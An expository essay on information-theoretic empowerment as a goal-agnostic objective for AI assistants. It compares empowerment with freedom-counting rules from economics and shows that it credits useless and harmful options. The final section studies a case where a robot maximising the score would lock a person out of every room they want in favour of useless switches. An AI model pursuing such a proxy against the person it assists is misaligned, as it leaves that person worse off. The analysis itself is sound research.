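# Does information-theoretic empowerment give credit for worthless and harmful states?

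## What empowerment measures and why it is proposed for AI assistance

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent (an animal, a robot or a person) could influence the states that follow its actions. Calculating it requires only a model of what the agent could do and what would follow, so nobody has to specify which results are good. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for artificial agents. Researchers have since proposed that an AI assistant could try to raise the empowerment of the person it helps, and so be useful without finding out what that person wants.

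### States, actions and bits

A state describes the world, or the part of it under study, at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard. An action is something the agent can do in that state. An action often doesn't fully determine the next state, so a model of the world lists, for each action, the probability of each possible next state.

The bit is a unit of uncertainty and of the information that removes it. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit. Learning which of four equally likely outcomes occurred gives two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. In general, $k$ equally likely outcomes carry $\log_2 k$ bits of uncertainty. When outcomes are not equally likely, the uncertainty is the entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. A coin with two heads has zero entropy because the result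 of a toss is certain.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Picture a panel with four buttons and four lamps, where each button lights a lamp of its own and somebody presses one button at random. Before the press, an onlooker faces four equally likely lamps, or 2 bits of uncertainty. An onlooker who learns which button it was has no uncertainty left about the lamp. The mutual information between button and lamp is the difference:

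$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A) = 2 - 0 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

Here $A$ is the action, $S$ is the resulting state, and $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the lamp also gives 2 bits about the button. This makes mutual information look like a measure of control, because it is the amount of information the resulting state contains about the agent's choice.

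As a measure of control, though, mutual information depends on which buttons the person usually presses. If they always press the first button, the lamp never varies and the mutual information is zero, although the panel works as well as before. Channel capacity doesn't depend on these habits. In the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, a channel is any process that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce. The panel has a capacity of 2 bits regardless of which buttons the person tends to press.

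### The definition and its simplest case

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated the agent's surroundings as a channel of this kind. The agent puts in a sequence of $n$ actions, $A_t^n$, starting at time $t$. After $n$ steps it takes a reading from its sensors, $S_{t+n}$. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

The maximum is taken over every probability distribution $p(a_t^n)$ the agent could use to pick its action sequences, so empowerment does not depend on what the agent actually does. The modeller chooses the number of steps $n$, called the horizon.

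Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ended the channel at the sensor to exclude influence that the agent never perceives. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make one particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives any effect of this will never know about the ability. Later work on assistants mostly replaces the sensor reading with the state of the world. The two versions agree when the person can observe everything that the state describes.

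If every action has a certain result, the formula collapses into a count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early research, set out the steps. When the action settles the state, $H(S\mid A)$ is zero and the mutual information is simply $H(S)$. Entropy is greatest when all possibilities are equally likely, and the agent can make them equally likely by spreading its choices evenly over the states it can reach. So:

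$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2(\text{number of distinguishable reachable states})$$

The panel with four buttons and four lamps therefore gives 2 bits. If all four buttons lit the same lamp, it would give $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The number of buttons does not matter in itself. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control.

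Noise makes empowerment lower than a count of reachable states would suggest. Suppose each of four buttons lights its own lamp half the time and the next lamp the other half, with the first lamp following the fourth. Every lamp is still reachable, but the capacity is only 1 bit. The first and third buttons never light the same lamp, so a person using only those two can choose reliably between two results, and no way of using all four buttons does better.

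The same 2005 paper gives a slightly larger example. An agent on an endless square grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for one step and $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits for five. (Five steps allow 3,125 different action sequences, but most end in the same cell as many others.) Adding a box that cannot move blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push instead raises empowerment nearby to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions, because the final state now includes both. If the agent has no sensor for the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Which states count as different therefore depends partly on what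 the modeller includes in the description.

### A drive that needs no task

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment because they were dissatisfied with utility functions, the formulas designers use to tell an artificial agent which situations to prefer. Designers have to invent and adjust a utility function for each task, and it rarely carries over to another. Klyubin and colleagues argued that death is too rare and too late a signal to teach an animal much, so evolution may have favoured a more immediate guide that works across situations. Their examples were sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account, each of which gives its owner more things to do. The companion paper summarised the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Players of the board game Othello had found something similar in "mobility", the number of moves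 open to a player, which is worth increasing when other things are equal.

Salge and colleagues named three properties that such a guide should have. It should be local, so that an agent can calculate it from how its own surroundings respond, without a map of the whole world. It should be universal, applying in the same form to a bacterium and a robot. And it should be task-independent, using no particular goal or outside reward. They gave the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say that owning one is better than not owning one, even with no bottle in sight and without imagining their whole lives with and without it. The thought behind this answer is that someone who can do many things is prepared for whatever comes up. Being healthy, rich or free seems preferable to its opposite for the same reason.

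The argument rests on the conjectures that empowerment is a proxy for preparedness and that preparedness is a proxy for success at survival and reproduction. Salge and colleagues presented these ideas as hypotheses and said that the work so far was not a conclusive argument for them. They also noted that the method fails when a designer wants the agent to reach a state from which it can do little, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there.

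Empowerment's universality had a visible drawback from the start. The measure does not depend on the "meaning" of actions or states, which Klyubin and colleagues counted as the main advantage of information theory. This seems acceptable for a bacterium or a simulated maze-runner, but less obviously so for a person with plans.

### Raising somebody else's empowerment

In rough terms, an agent that seeks its own empowerment predicts the state that would follow each available action, calculates the empowerment it would have there, and takes the action with the highest value. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) instead have the robot choose its actions by evaluating the channel from a human's actions to what that human later perceives.

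They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm. They argued that no robot of the time could apply such a rule, because it could not work out what "harm" covers, which lawyers also dispute. They proposed that human empowerment take over part of this law's role. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being affected. When the person is near the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in it, because they can then get past. It is lower if the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. A robot that acts to increase the person's empowerment therefore steps into the beam, without a rule about lasers or any information about whether the person wants to pass.

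Salge and Polani's proposal requires the robot to recognise the person and have a model of what that person can do and perceive. How far ahead the robot looks also matters. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would miss cases where less freedom now prevents damage later, as they said environmental law does. They offered the measure as a heuristic and said explicitly that it is not a complete account of ethical behaviour.

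Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a method for training assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They added a term to the reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

The states of the assistant and the human are $s_a$ and $s_h$. The first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much weight the human's empowerment has relative to them. The method is meant to keep the person as the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person down it or clear a path, and the method favours clearing a path.

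*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) compares the assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. It uses a variant called effective empowerment, which is calculated from the person's actual behaviour instead of maximised over possible behaviours. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the approach to language models that help programmers. The assistant writes the predictable code and stops where the next step is hard to predict, on the theory that the programmer has a real choice to make there.

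### The alternative: working out what the person wants

The usual approach to assistance is goal inference. Most of these papers cite a formal model called an assistance game, in which a human and a machine work towards a shared reward that only the human knows. The machine estimates the reward from what the human does and acts on that estimate.

Du and colleagues illustrated how this goes wrong with a robot that controls four doors in a corridor. The person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B and opens that one. A robot that instead acts to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not add empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. The person gets through even though the robot doesn't know which door they want.

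The example reflects several objections to inferring people's goals from their behaviour. A person's first few steps fit many destinations. Myers and colleagues noted that people may not know their own goals or may revise them, and that they often act in ways that serve their stated goals badly, which misleads the machine. Ellis and colleagues extended the criticism to training on human ratings, which takes a lot of labour and can teach a system to manipulate the people who rate it.

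Misspecification, where the person's true goal is missing from the list of candidates, seems to be the hardest problem for goal inference methods to escape. An assistant that is unsure of the goal or has missed a change of mind can recover by continuing to watch, but watching cannot add a missing goal to the list. The assistant's own mistakes can also prevent it from getting more evidence. In simulations by Du and colleagues, an assistant with a wrong or uncertain estimate sometimes pushed a block onto the spot the person was trying to reach. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and the two stayed stuck. Du and colleagues accepted that goal inference is the better method when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

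Heitzig and Potham (2026) make the strongest claim for goal-agnostic objectives, which a machine can compute without knowing, inferring or assuming what a person wants. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they write that assistance games assume a true utility function that a machine can identify, whereas human goals change and may not be identifiable at all. Their working hypothesis is that a "completely goal-agnostic approach" is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. But they reject channel capacity as the measure because, they argue, it has no clear connection to a person's ability to attain goals.

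That objection has some force even by the standards of empowerment's supporters. Ellis and colleagues described empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward, so what the person wants is still the standard of success, although the assistant never consults it. The difficulty of inferring goals is a good reason to look for a proxy, but it is not evidence that the number of states a person can reach is a sound one. Does empowerment give an assistant credit for opening up states that are worthless or harmful to the person? If it does, can anyone correct the score without giving the assistant information about what the person wants?

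## Counting options and the objection that bad options should not count

Economists encountered the problem of worthless and harmful options before anyone had defined empowerment. Around 1990, several of them were looking for a way to compare how much freedom people have by comparing their menus. A menu, or opportunity set, is a set of alternatives from which a person can choose exactly one. The simplest way to compare two menus is to count the alternatives on each. When every action has only one possible result and every option leads to a different state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks menus in the same order as counting does. In that case, at least, an argument against counting options is also an argument against empowerment.

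Most economists value a set of options by the best one in it, so the other options make no difference. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010), a review of research on ranking such sets, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By the usual method, Jill is no better off choosing civil engineering from a wide range of attractive occupations than she would be if it were the only one open to her. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake has to explain what the unchosen occupations are worth. One possible answer is that having more of them is good, whatever they are.

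### Three axioms that lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed axioms that a ranking of menus by freedom should satisfy. They were interested in freedom as valuable in itself, not as a means to a better outcome. Here $X \succ Y$ means that menu $X$ offers more freedom than menu $Y$, and $X \sim Y$ means that they offer the same amount.

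Their axiom of indifference between no-choice situations ranks all one-option menus equally, whatever the option is. Someone who can only read has no choice, and neither does someone who can only walk, so $\{\text{read}\} \sim \{\text{walk}\}$.

Under strict monotonicity, having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them. For example, being able to read or walk gives more freedom than being able only to read, so $\{\text{read, walk}\} \succ \{\text{read}\}$. This axiom, too, applies to any pair of options.

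Under independence, adding the same new option to two menus leaves their order unchanged, and so does removing an option that they share. For example, $\{\text{read, walk}\} \succ \{\text{cook}\}$ if and only if $\{\text{read, walk, sing}\} \succ \{\text{cook, sing}\}$. The ranking must also be transitive, so if $X$ offers at least as much freedom as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, then $X$ offers at least as much as $Z$.

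Each of these looks harmless on a small menu of pleasant activities. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies them all, and it is the counting rule, by which one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it contains more alternatives. Two menus make the result easier to assess:

$$A = \{\text{read},\ \text{walk},\ \text{cook}\}$$

$$B = \{\text{read},\ \text{switch}_1,\ \text{switch}_2,\ \text{switch}_3,\ \text{step into traffic}\}$$

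None of the switches does anything, and stepping into traffic would probably kill the person. The counting rule ranks menu B higher, by 5 options to 3.

The axioms lead to this verdict in a few steps. By indifference, $\{\text{walk}\} \sim \{\text{switch}_1\}$. Independence permits adding reading and cooking to both sides:

$$\{\text{read, walk, cook}\} \sim \{\text{read, switch}_1\text{, cook}\}$$

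In effect, this replaces the walk with a useless switch without any loss of freedom. Replacing cooking with the second switch in the same way shows that menu A offers exactly as much freedom as $\{\text{read, switch}_1, \text{switch}_2\}$.

It remains to add the options that are still missing from menu B. By strict monotonicity, $\{\text{read, switch}_3\} \succ \{\text{read}\}$. Adding the other two switches to both sides gives:

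$$\{\text{read, switch}_1, \text{switch}_2, \text{switch}_3\} \succ \{\text{read, switch}_1, \text{switch}_2\}$$

By the same reasoning, adding the option of stepping into traffic increases freedom again. Menu B therefore offers more freedom than a menu that ties with A, so it offers more than A.

The argument works for all menus because it never uses any fact about what the options are. It works by selecting from the larger of two menus as many options as the smaller one has, exchanging the smaller menu's options one at a time until it matches that selection, and then adding the rest. Foster gives a full proof and points out that the comparability of every pair of menus follows from the axioms, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

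In their summary, Pattanaik and Xu called the axioms "plausible" and the counting rule "naive", and they treated the theorem as a reason to doubt the independence axiom. They objected that this axiom ignores how similar options are. For example, a red car adds less to a menu that already has a blue car than to one that has only a train.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen, the economist whose work had prompted much of this research, raised a different objection in papers of 1990 and 1991. He argued that the freedom a menu gives a person depends on what that person thinks of the options. He compared a menu of three options that someone regards as bad, to varying degrees, with a menu of three that the same person regards as good. The counting rule ranks the two menus as offering equal freedom, which Sen found odd. According to Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based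 freedom rankings*, Sen's papers led to a large body of work on rankings that use people's preferences to value the options.

Sen's two menus tie because the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations allows each good option to be exchanged for a bad one. If each menu has only one option, the tie follows from this axiom alone, which implies that a person who can only go for a walk has the same freedom as a person who can only step into traffic. Sen's example does not depend on similarity between options, since the bad alternatives can be as unlike each other as the good ones.

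Someone could defend this by saying that if the question is how much choice a person has, neither of these people has any, however much worse off one of them is. This defence is somewhat less appealing for larger menus, because independence extends the judgment about single options to menus of every size. A person who accepts the tie between two one-option menus may well reject the tie between Sen's two three-option menus.

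Foster weakened the axioms in turn to test how much the counting rule depends on each. He first replaced strict monotonicity with the milder requirement that a second option never lowers freedom. Only the counting rule and a trivial ranking, on which all menus offer the same freedom, then satisfy the axioms. He next weakened independence, keeping the part about adding an option to both menus but dropping the part about removing one. This also allows rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it.

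None of these rankings puts menu A above menu B. The two menus tie if the limit is three or lower, and B ranks higher if it is four or higher. Foster concluded that the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations contributes most to Pattanaik and Xu's result. If that axiom is kept with the milder versions of the other two, what the options are like cannot affect the ranking.

Foster also considered the axiom reasonable when nothing is known about the quality of the options, because treating them alike may then be the best anyone can do. In that case, the objection that counting ignores quality fails. But where information about a person's preferences is available, he thought that supporters of the axiom should explain why the ranking should ignore it. Designers of goal-agnostic assistants can answer that inferring what people want is unreliable. However, unreliable inference can still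 provide some information. An assistant can be unsure whether someone would rather read or cook and still have excellent grounds for thinking that they don't want to be hit by a car.

### Useless options and terrible options

Two sorts of option in Menu B seem not to deserve credit. The switches are useless, and the step into traffic is terrible. People who object to counting options often raise both complaints together, but answering one does not answer the other.

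In this example, the harmless switches do more to put the menus in the wrong order than the lethal option does, because there are more of them. If a revised rule gives useless options no credit but counts everything else, menu B scores 2, for reading and for stepping into traffic, and menu A ranks higher with 3. If the rule instead ignores terrible options but counts useless ones, B scores 4 and still ranks above A. Even if the rule subtracts a point for the terrible option, the menus only tie.

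The complaints also conflict with the axioms in different ways. If a useless switch adds nothing, then $\{\text{read, switch}_1\} \sim \{\text{read}\}$, which contradicts strict monotonicity. The natural repair is the milder version, on which a new option may leave freedom where it was. As Foster's result implies, this is not enough. Indifference still makes $\{\text{walk}\} \sim \{\text{switch}_1\}$, and adding reading to both sides gives:

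$$\{\text{read, walk}\} \sim \{\text{read, switch}_1\}$$

If the switch adds nothing to reading, then the walk adds nothing either. So anyone who counts a walk but not a dead switch must reject either indifference between no-choice situations or the part of independence that Foster considered fundamental.

The same reasoning applies to the view that a terrible option adds nothing. But some people think a terrible option makes a menu worse, and this view conflicts even with the milder version of monotonicity. Foster thought few people would deny the milder version when the question is about freedom. Whether they should seems to depend on how an option gets picked from the menu.

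Foster describes two cases in which the person does not choose the option. If the option is picked at random, adding a bad one to the menu lowers the person's expected outcome. If a mortal enemy picks, the person gets the worst option on the menu, so adding more can only hurt. Pattanaik and Xu's framework excludes both cases because it gives the person complete control. Foster credits the economist Walter Bossert with observing that the framework leaves no chance of an undesirable option coming about by accident.

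Being able to step into traffic does no harm to a careful adult who will never do it, but it endangers a toddler, someone who is drunk and anyone who might trip. The objection that terrible options subtract value is therefore strongest for people who make mistakes, as everyone sometimes does. Pressing a useless switch by mistake, in contrast, wastes a moment at most.

### Freedom and the value of freedom

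The philosopher Ian Carter, whose fullest treatment of the subject is *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), replies to Sen that how much freedom a person has is a separate question from how much that freedom is worth. Sen's example shows that three good options are worth more than three bad ones, but not that they provide more freedom. On this view, being able to step into traffic can add to a person's freedom without adding anything worth having.

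The distinction fits how people talk about restrictions. Suppose the council puts a fence along the road. If terrible options add no freedom, the fence takes no freedom away, and the council does not have to justify it. It seems more natural to say that the fence restricts people a little but that the restriction is well worth it. If freedom depended on the quality of the options, a government could also remove any option it considered bad and claim that everyone was as free as before.

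Costella also reports an argument by Carter and others that options can matter even if nobody takes them, because freedom lets people refuse what they want to refuse, and agency requires that ability. A woman who keeps a promise she could have broken has done something that a woman with no means of breaking it has not. Bad options can provide this opportunity for refusal as well as good ones. In her own account, Costella values choosing as a way of expressing oneself, and she adds the condition that a new option must differ meaningfully from those already available. A second or third dead switch would hardly qualify, so the argument about refusal supports counting bad options more than it supports counting useless ones.

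Carter's reply defends counting options as a way to measure freedom, but it creates a problem for using the count as a goal. An engineer who tells an assistant to maximise the number of a person's options assumes that more options are better for that person, which is a claim about value. If bad options can add freedom that isn't worth having, the assistant could raise the count without doing the person any good. A supporter of the goal could answer that freedom has some value whatever the options are, as Carter believes.

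The rule that bad options add no value is also hard to state. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Johan Gustafsson argues that five conditions should hold if freedom of choice is valuable in itself: (1) a menu offers some of this value if rational people may differ about which option on it is best; (2) a menu with one option offers none; (3) adding an option never reduces the value; (4) adding an option that any rational person must rank below those already there does not increase it; and (5) comparisons between menus are transitive. Each condition sounds right, but Gustafsson argues that in one case they cannot all be true.

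A version of this problem arises if the rule about inferior options covers any option that every rational person would rank below the best one on the menu. Suppose rational people might disagree about whether to read or to walk, but would all rather go to a particular concert. The menu $\{\text{read, walk}\}$ then has some value, and adding the concert cannot reduce it, so $\{\text{concert, read, walk}\}$ must have some value too. But a menu with only the concert has no value as freedom of choice, and under the rule neither reading nor walking can add any, because everyone prefers the concert. It follows that $\{\text{concert, read, walk}\}$ has no value, which is a contradiction. Even someone who accepts Carter's distinction and applies the rule only to value must therefore reject one of the other assumptions to keep it.

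### How people rank menus

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people to test whether people in general distinguish freedom from its value in the way Carter does. The respondents were from Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the samples matched each country's population in age and gender.

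Participants read about two men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who needed the same low-risk operation and four days in hospital afterwards. The men differed only in which hospitals their insurance plans covered. Each hospital had separate percentage ratings for staff and comfort. The doctors were equally good everywhere, and the instructions made clear that the choice of hospital would not affect the men's health.

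Each participant compared fifteen pairs of plans, with one to three hospitals on each plan. For every pair they answered three questions: which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. Ferreira and colleagues call the last one the welfare question.

Three of the comparisons are closely related to the dispute about bad options. In each, one man could choose between two good hospitals, one rated 70 for staff and 90 for comfort, the other 71 for staff and 89 for comfort. The other man could choose between the same two hospitals and a third that was worse than either for both staff and comfort. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer.

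| Ratings of the third hospital (staff, comfort) | More freedom: larger plan | Same freedom | More freedom: smaller plan | Better overall: larger plan | Equally good | Better overall: smaller plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68, 88 (slightly worse) | 66.9 | 24.4 | 8.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 | 14.5 |
| 60, 60 (bad) | 63.9 | 25.6 | 10.4 | 35.6 | 45.7 | 18.8 |
| 20, 30 (very bad) | 55.2 | 29.9 | 14.9 | 24.6 | 47.7 | 27.6 |

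More than half of the participants thought even the very bad hospital gave the man more freedom. Only a quarter thought it made his plan better, and slightly more than a quarter thought it made the plan worse. When participants compared a plan that had three mediocre hospitals with one that had a single excellent hospital, 68.5% said the first gave more freedom, but 72.5% said the second was better overall.

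Participants were more divided over the axiom that Sen's example puts in question. They compared a man whose only hospital was rated 80 on both counts with a man whose only hospital was rated 60 on both. While 55.0% said that the men had the same freedom, 42.2% said that the man with the better hospital had more. A large minority let quality affect their judgments of freedom itself, even though neither man had a choice.

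Ferreira and colleagues also identified which of 23 ranking rules best fitted each person's fifteen answers, allowing for some random responses. For freedom, the plain counting rule best fitted 38% of participants, and the counting rule and its close relatives together accounted for 68%. For welfare, that family accounted for only 16%, while rules based on the best option on the menu accounted for 37%. The welfare answers were also less consistent with any of the rules. The pattern was broadly similar in all ten countries.

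Most people seem to give freedom some weight of its own, but not enough for every added option to improve a menu. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant believed that one plan offered more freedom than the other but did not contain a better hospital. In 48% of these cases, the participant still judged the freer plan to be better overall. Among participants who faced at least one such case, 85% made that judgment at least once.

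The order of the questions had a small effect. The counting rule fitted 42% of participants who were asked about freedom first and 34% of those who were asked about the best hospital first. Everyone judged freedom and overall quality side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two as different things.

A more serious limitation is that the hospitals are less bad than the options on menu B. A hospital rated 20 for staff and 30 for comfort would be unpleasant, but it would not injure anyone, and a slightly inferior hospital can still treat patients, whereas a dead switch does nothing. Participants were also judging on behalf of strangers. Ferreira and colleagues contrast their findings with a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in which people choosing for themselves valued a menu at less than their favourite item on it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the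 people in that experiment were afraid of choosing badly from a larger menu.

Fear of mistakes may also explain why some participants preferred the plan without the very bad hospital. The share who preferred the plan without the third hospital rose from 14.5% when that hospital was slightly worse to 27.6% when it was very bad. A rule that only counts options would give the man the same credit for the third hospital in all three cases.

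## How states nobody wants raise the empowerment score

Empowerment also gives the same credit for the third hospital however bad it is. Suppose a man can reliably get into any hospital on his plan. Two hospitals give him $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit and three give him $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and the ratings for staff and comfort don't appear in the calculation. In simple worlds, where actions never fail, empowerment and the counting rule always agree. They differ when actions can fail, but for reasons unrelated to how good the results are.

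### The counting rule in bits

In a one-step world where every action's result is certain, menu $X$ scores $\log_2 |X|$, where $|X|$ is the number of different results on it. Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms are easy to check against this formula.

Indifference between no-choice situations holds because $\log_2 1 = 0$, so every menu with one result scores zero, whether that result is a walk or a road accident. Strict monotonicity holds because adding a second result raises the score from 0 bits to 1.

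The score satisfies independence. Adding the same new result to menus $X$ and $Y$ changes their scores to $\log_2(|X|+1)$ and $\log_2(|Y|+1)$. The larger menu still has the higher score, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. Removing a shared result preserves the order for the same reason. The gap between the scores can change, since a new result adds 1 bit to a menu of one but only 0.14 bits to a menu of ten, but the axiom is only about order. Any ranking by a numerical score is also transitive.

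Pattanaik and Xu's theorem then leaves the counting rule as the only possible ranking. Menu A (reading, walking and cooking) scores $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, while Menu B (reading, three dead switches and a step into traffic) scores $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

However, menu B has five different results only if the description of the world includes the positions of the switches, which move when pressed even though they control nothing. If the description leaves those positions out, all three switches lead to the same state. Menu B then has three results (reading, nothing and an accident), and the menus tie at 1.58 bits.

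The counting rule counts alternatives, whereas empowerment counts the results that are distinct in the model. Empowerment can therefore break two of the axioms when a menu lists actions instead of results. If the model leaves out the switches, adding a second switch to $\{\text{switch}_1\}$ does not raise empowerment, which violates strict monotonicity. Adding the same switch to $\{\text{read}\}$ raises empowerment by 1 bit. The two menus tied before the addition but not after it, which violates independence.

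This improves on counting actions, because pure duplicates no longer raise the score. But it depends on the modeller having left the switches out, and it still gives credit for the step into traffic, which has a very distinct result.

### When actions can fail

A panel with two buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp, has a capacity of 1 bit. A third button that lights one of the same two lamps at random gives the person an extra action, but the capacity is still 1 bit.

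To see why, suppose the person presses the new button with probability $p$. Before an onlooker learns which button was pressed, their uncertainty about the lamp is at most 1 bit. Afterwards, $p$ bits remain on average, because the new button leaves the lamp completely uncertain. The mutual information is therefore at most $1 - p$ bits, which is greatest when the person never uses the new button. Likewise, no action can raise empowerment if it only gambles among results the person could already bring about reliably, because they could get the same gamble by tossing a coin to choose between the old buttons.

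A third button that sometimes lights a third lamp increases the panel's capacity. The table shows the capacity for different probabilities that the button lights the third lamp. Otherwise, it lights one of the first two lamps, with equal chances.

| Chance that the third button lights the third lamp | Capacity of the panel |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 bits |
| 90% | 1.40 bits |
| 50% | 1.09 bits |
| 0% | 1.00 bit |

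Three lamps are reachable in each of the first three rows, so counting reachable states would give those rows the same score. Capacity falls because an onlooker who sees the first lamp light up can't be sure whether the person pressed the first button or pressed the third and it failed. At 50%, the mix of presses that carries the most information uses the third button only about 12% of the time.

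This discount depends only on reliability. It seems sensible, since a person has less control over a result they can only sometimes bring about, but it can favor a worthless result over a valuable one. If a treatment that cures an illness half the time replaces the unreliable button, and a dead switch that always moves replaces the reliable one, the treatment raises the patient's empowerment by 0.09 bits and the switch raises it by 0.58. Here, discounting for noise gives a worse ranking than plain counting, which would give the treatment and the switch equal credit.

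### Why renaming the results changes nothing

It is legitimate to replace a lamp with a cure because the formula for mutual information contains only probabilities:

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

The state $s$ appears only as an index that matches up the probabilities that belong together. Swapping the names "cured" and "dead" throughout the model reorders the terms of the sum without changing them. The sum therefore stays the same for every way of choosing the actions, and so does its maximum. A state affects empowerment only through how probable each action makes it.

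The renaming has to be one-to-one. Giving two states the same name merges them, which can lower the score, as it did for the unrecorded switches.

Sen's complaint about the three good options and the three bad ones therefore applies to empowerment even when actions can fail and the counting rule no longer holds. If the probabilities match, the two menus get the same empowerment score. Klyubin and colleagues counted this independence from "meaning" as an advantage.

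Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran into this problem in *First Contact* while designing interfaces to turn a person's raw signals, such as hand gestures or eye movements, into the actions of a robot or computer without knowing what the person was trying to do. One candidate objective was the information that passes from the person's command to the next state of the world. They pointed out that randomly shuffling the key bindings of a QWERTY keyboard leaves this quantity unchanged, because every key still types exactly one character and every character still has a key. The new layout would probably be much less intuitive, though.

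A typist who learned the shuffled layout could write anything they could write before. Capacity therefore correctly measures what is possible on the keyboard, but not whether the typist can find the right key.

That omission can matter a great deal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe an interface for a person who has one of two goals. It delivers the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. They then swap the two results while the person behaves as before. In both versions, the outcome gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing, even though the person never succeeds after the swap.

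Reddy and colleagues added a second term to distinguish a good keyboard from a shuffled one. It measures how much information the current state gives about the person's next command. They assumed that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive and more random ones when it confuses them. Rewarding consistency alone would be a mistake, because an interface could be so frustrating that the person always sends the same command. The combined score therefore goes up when people use a wide range of commands overall, too.

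Reddy and colleagues tested the score on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games. The score's average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, and in each of five domains people did best on the interface with the highest score. This is moderately good evidence that the score can identify interfaces that people find easy to use.

The combined score is still insensitive to what the results are like. It is the mutual information between the command and the change the command produces in the world, so renaming the results one-to-one doesn't change it either. The worth of a result can affect the score only through how people behave, which is also the evidence the assistant uses in a goal-inference method.

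### A board of useless switches

Renaming states doesn't change the empowerment score, so a useless state can add as much to it as a valuable one. Most environments also have far more useless states than valuable ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the possible states of the world. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is. An assistant that maximises capacity still has a reason to offer them control over the dust.

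They prove this with a small invented environment. A person stands in a hub with a board of seven switches and four rooms leading off it. The person wants to enter one of the rooms, and the robot helping them doesn't know which. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. The robot can either keep the board working and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the board.

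| What the robot does | Distinguishable courses of events | Empowerment | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board works, doors blocked | $8^3 = 512$ | 9 bits | none of 4 |
| Doors open, board frozen | $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ | 3.70 bits | all 4 |

When the board works, the person can flip any of the seven switches, push at a blocked door, or wait. Pushing and waiting both change nothing, so each step has eight possible outcomes. Over three steps there are $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ possible sequences of outcomes, and $\log_2 512 = 9$.

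When the doors are open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, and then stays there. That gives twelve possible sequences of events, plus a thirteenth in which the person waits the whole time. Since $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$, the board scores about 5.30 bits higher. A robot that chose the option with the higher score would shut the person out of every room they might want to enter.

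With $m$ switches, $N$ rooms and $T$ steps, the two scores are:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{board}} = T\log_2(m+1) \qquad\qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{doors}} = \log_2(NT+1)$$

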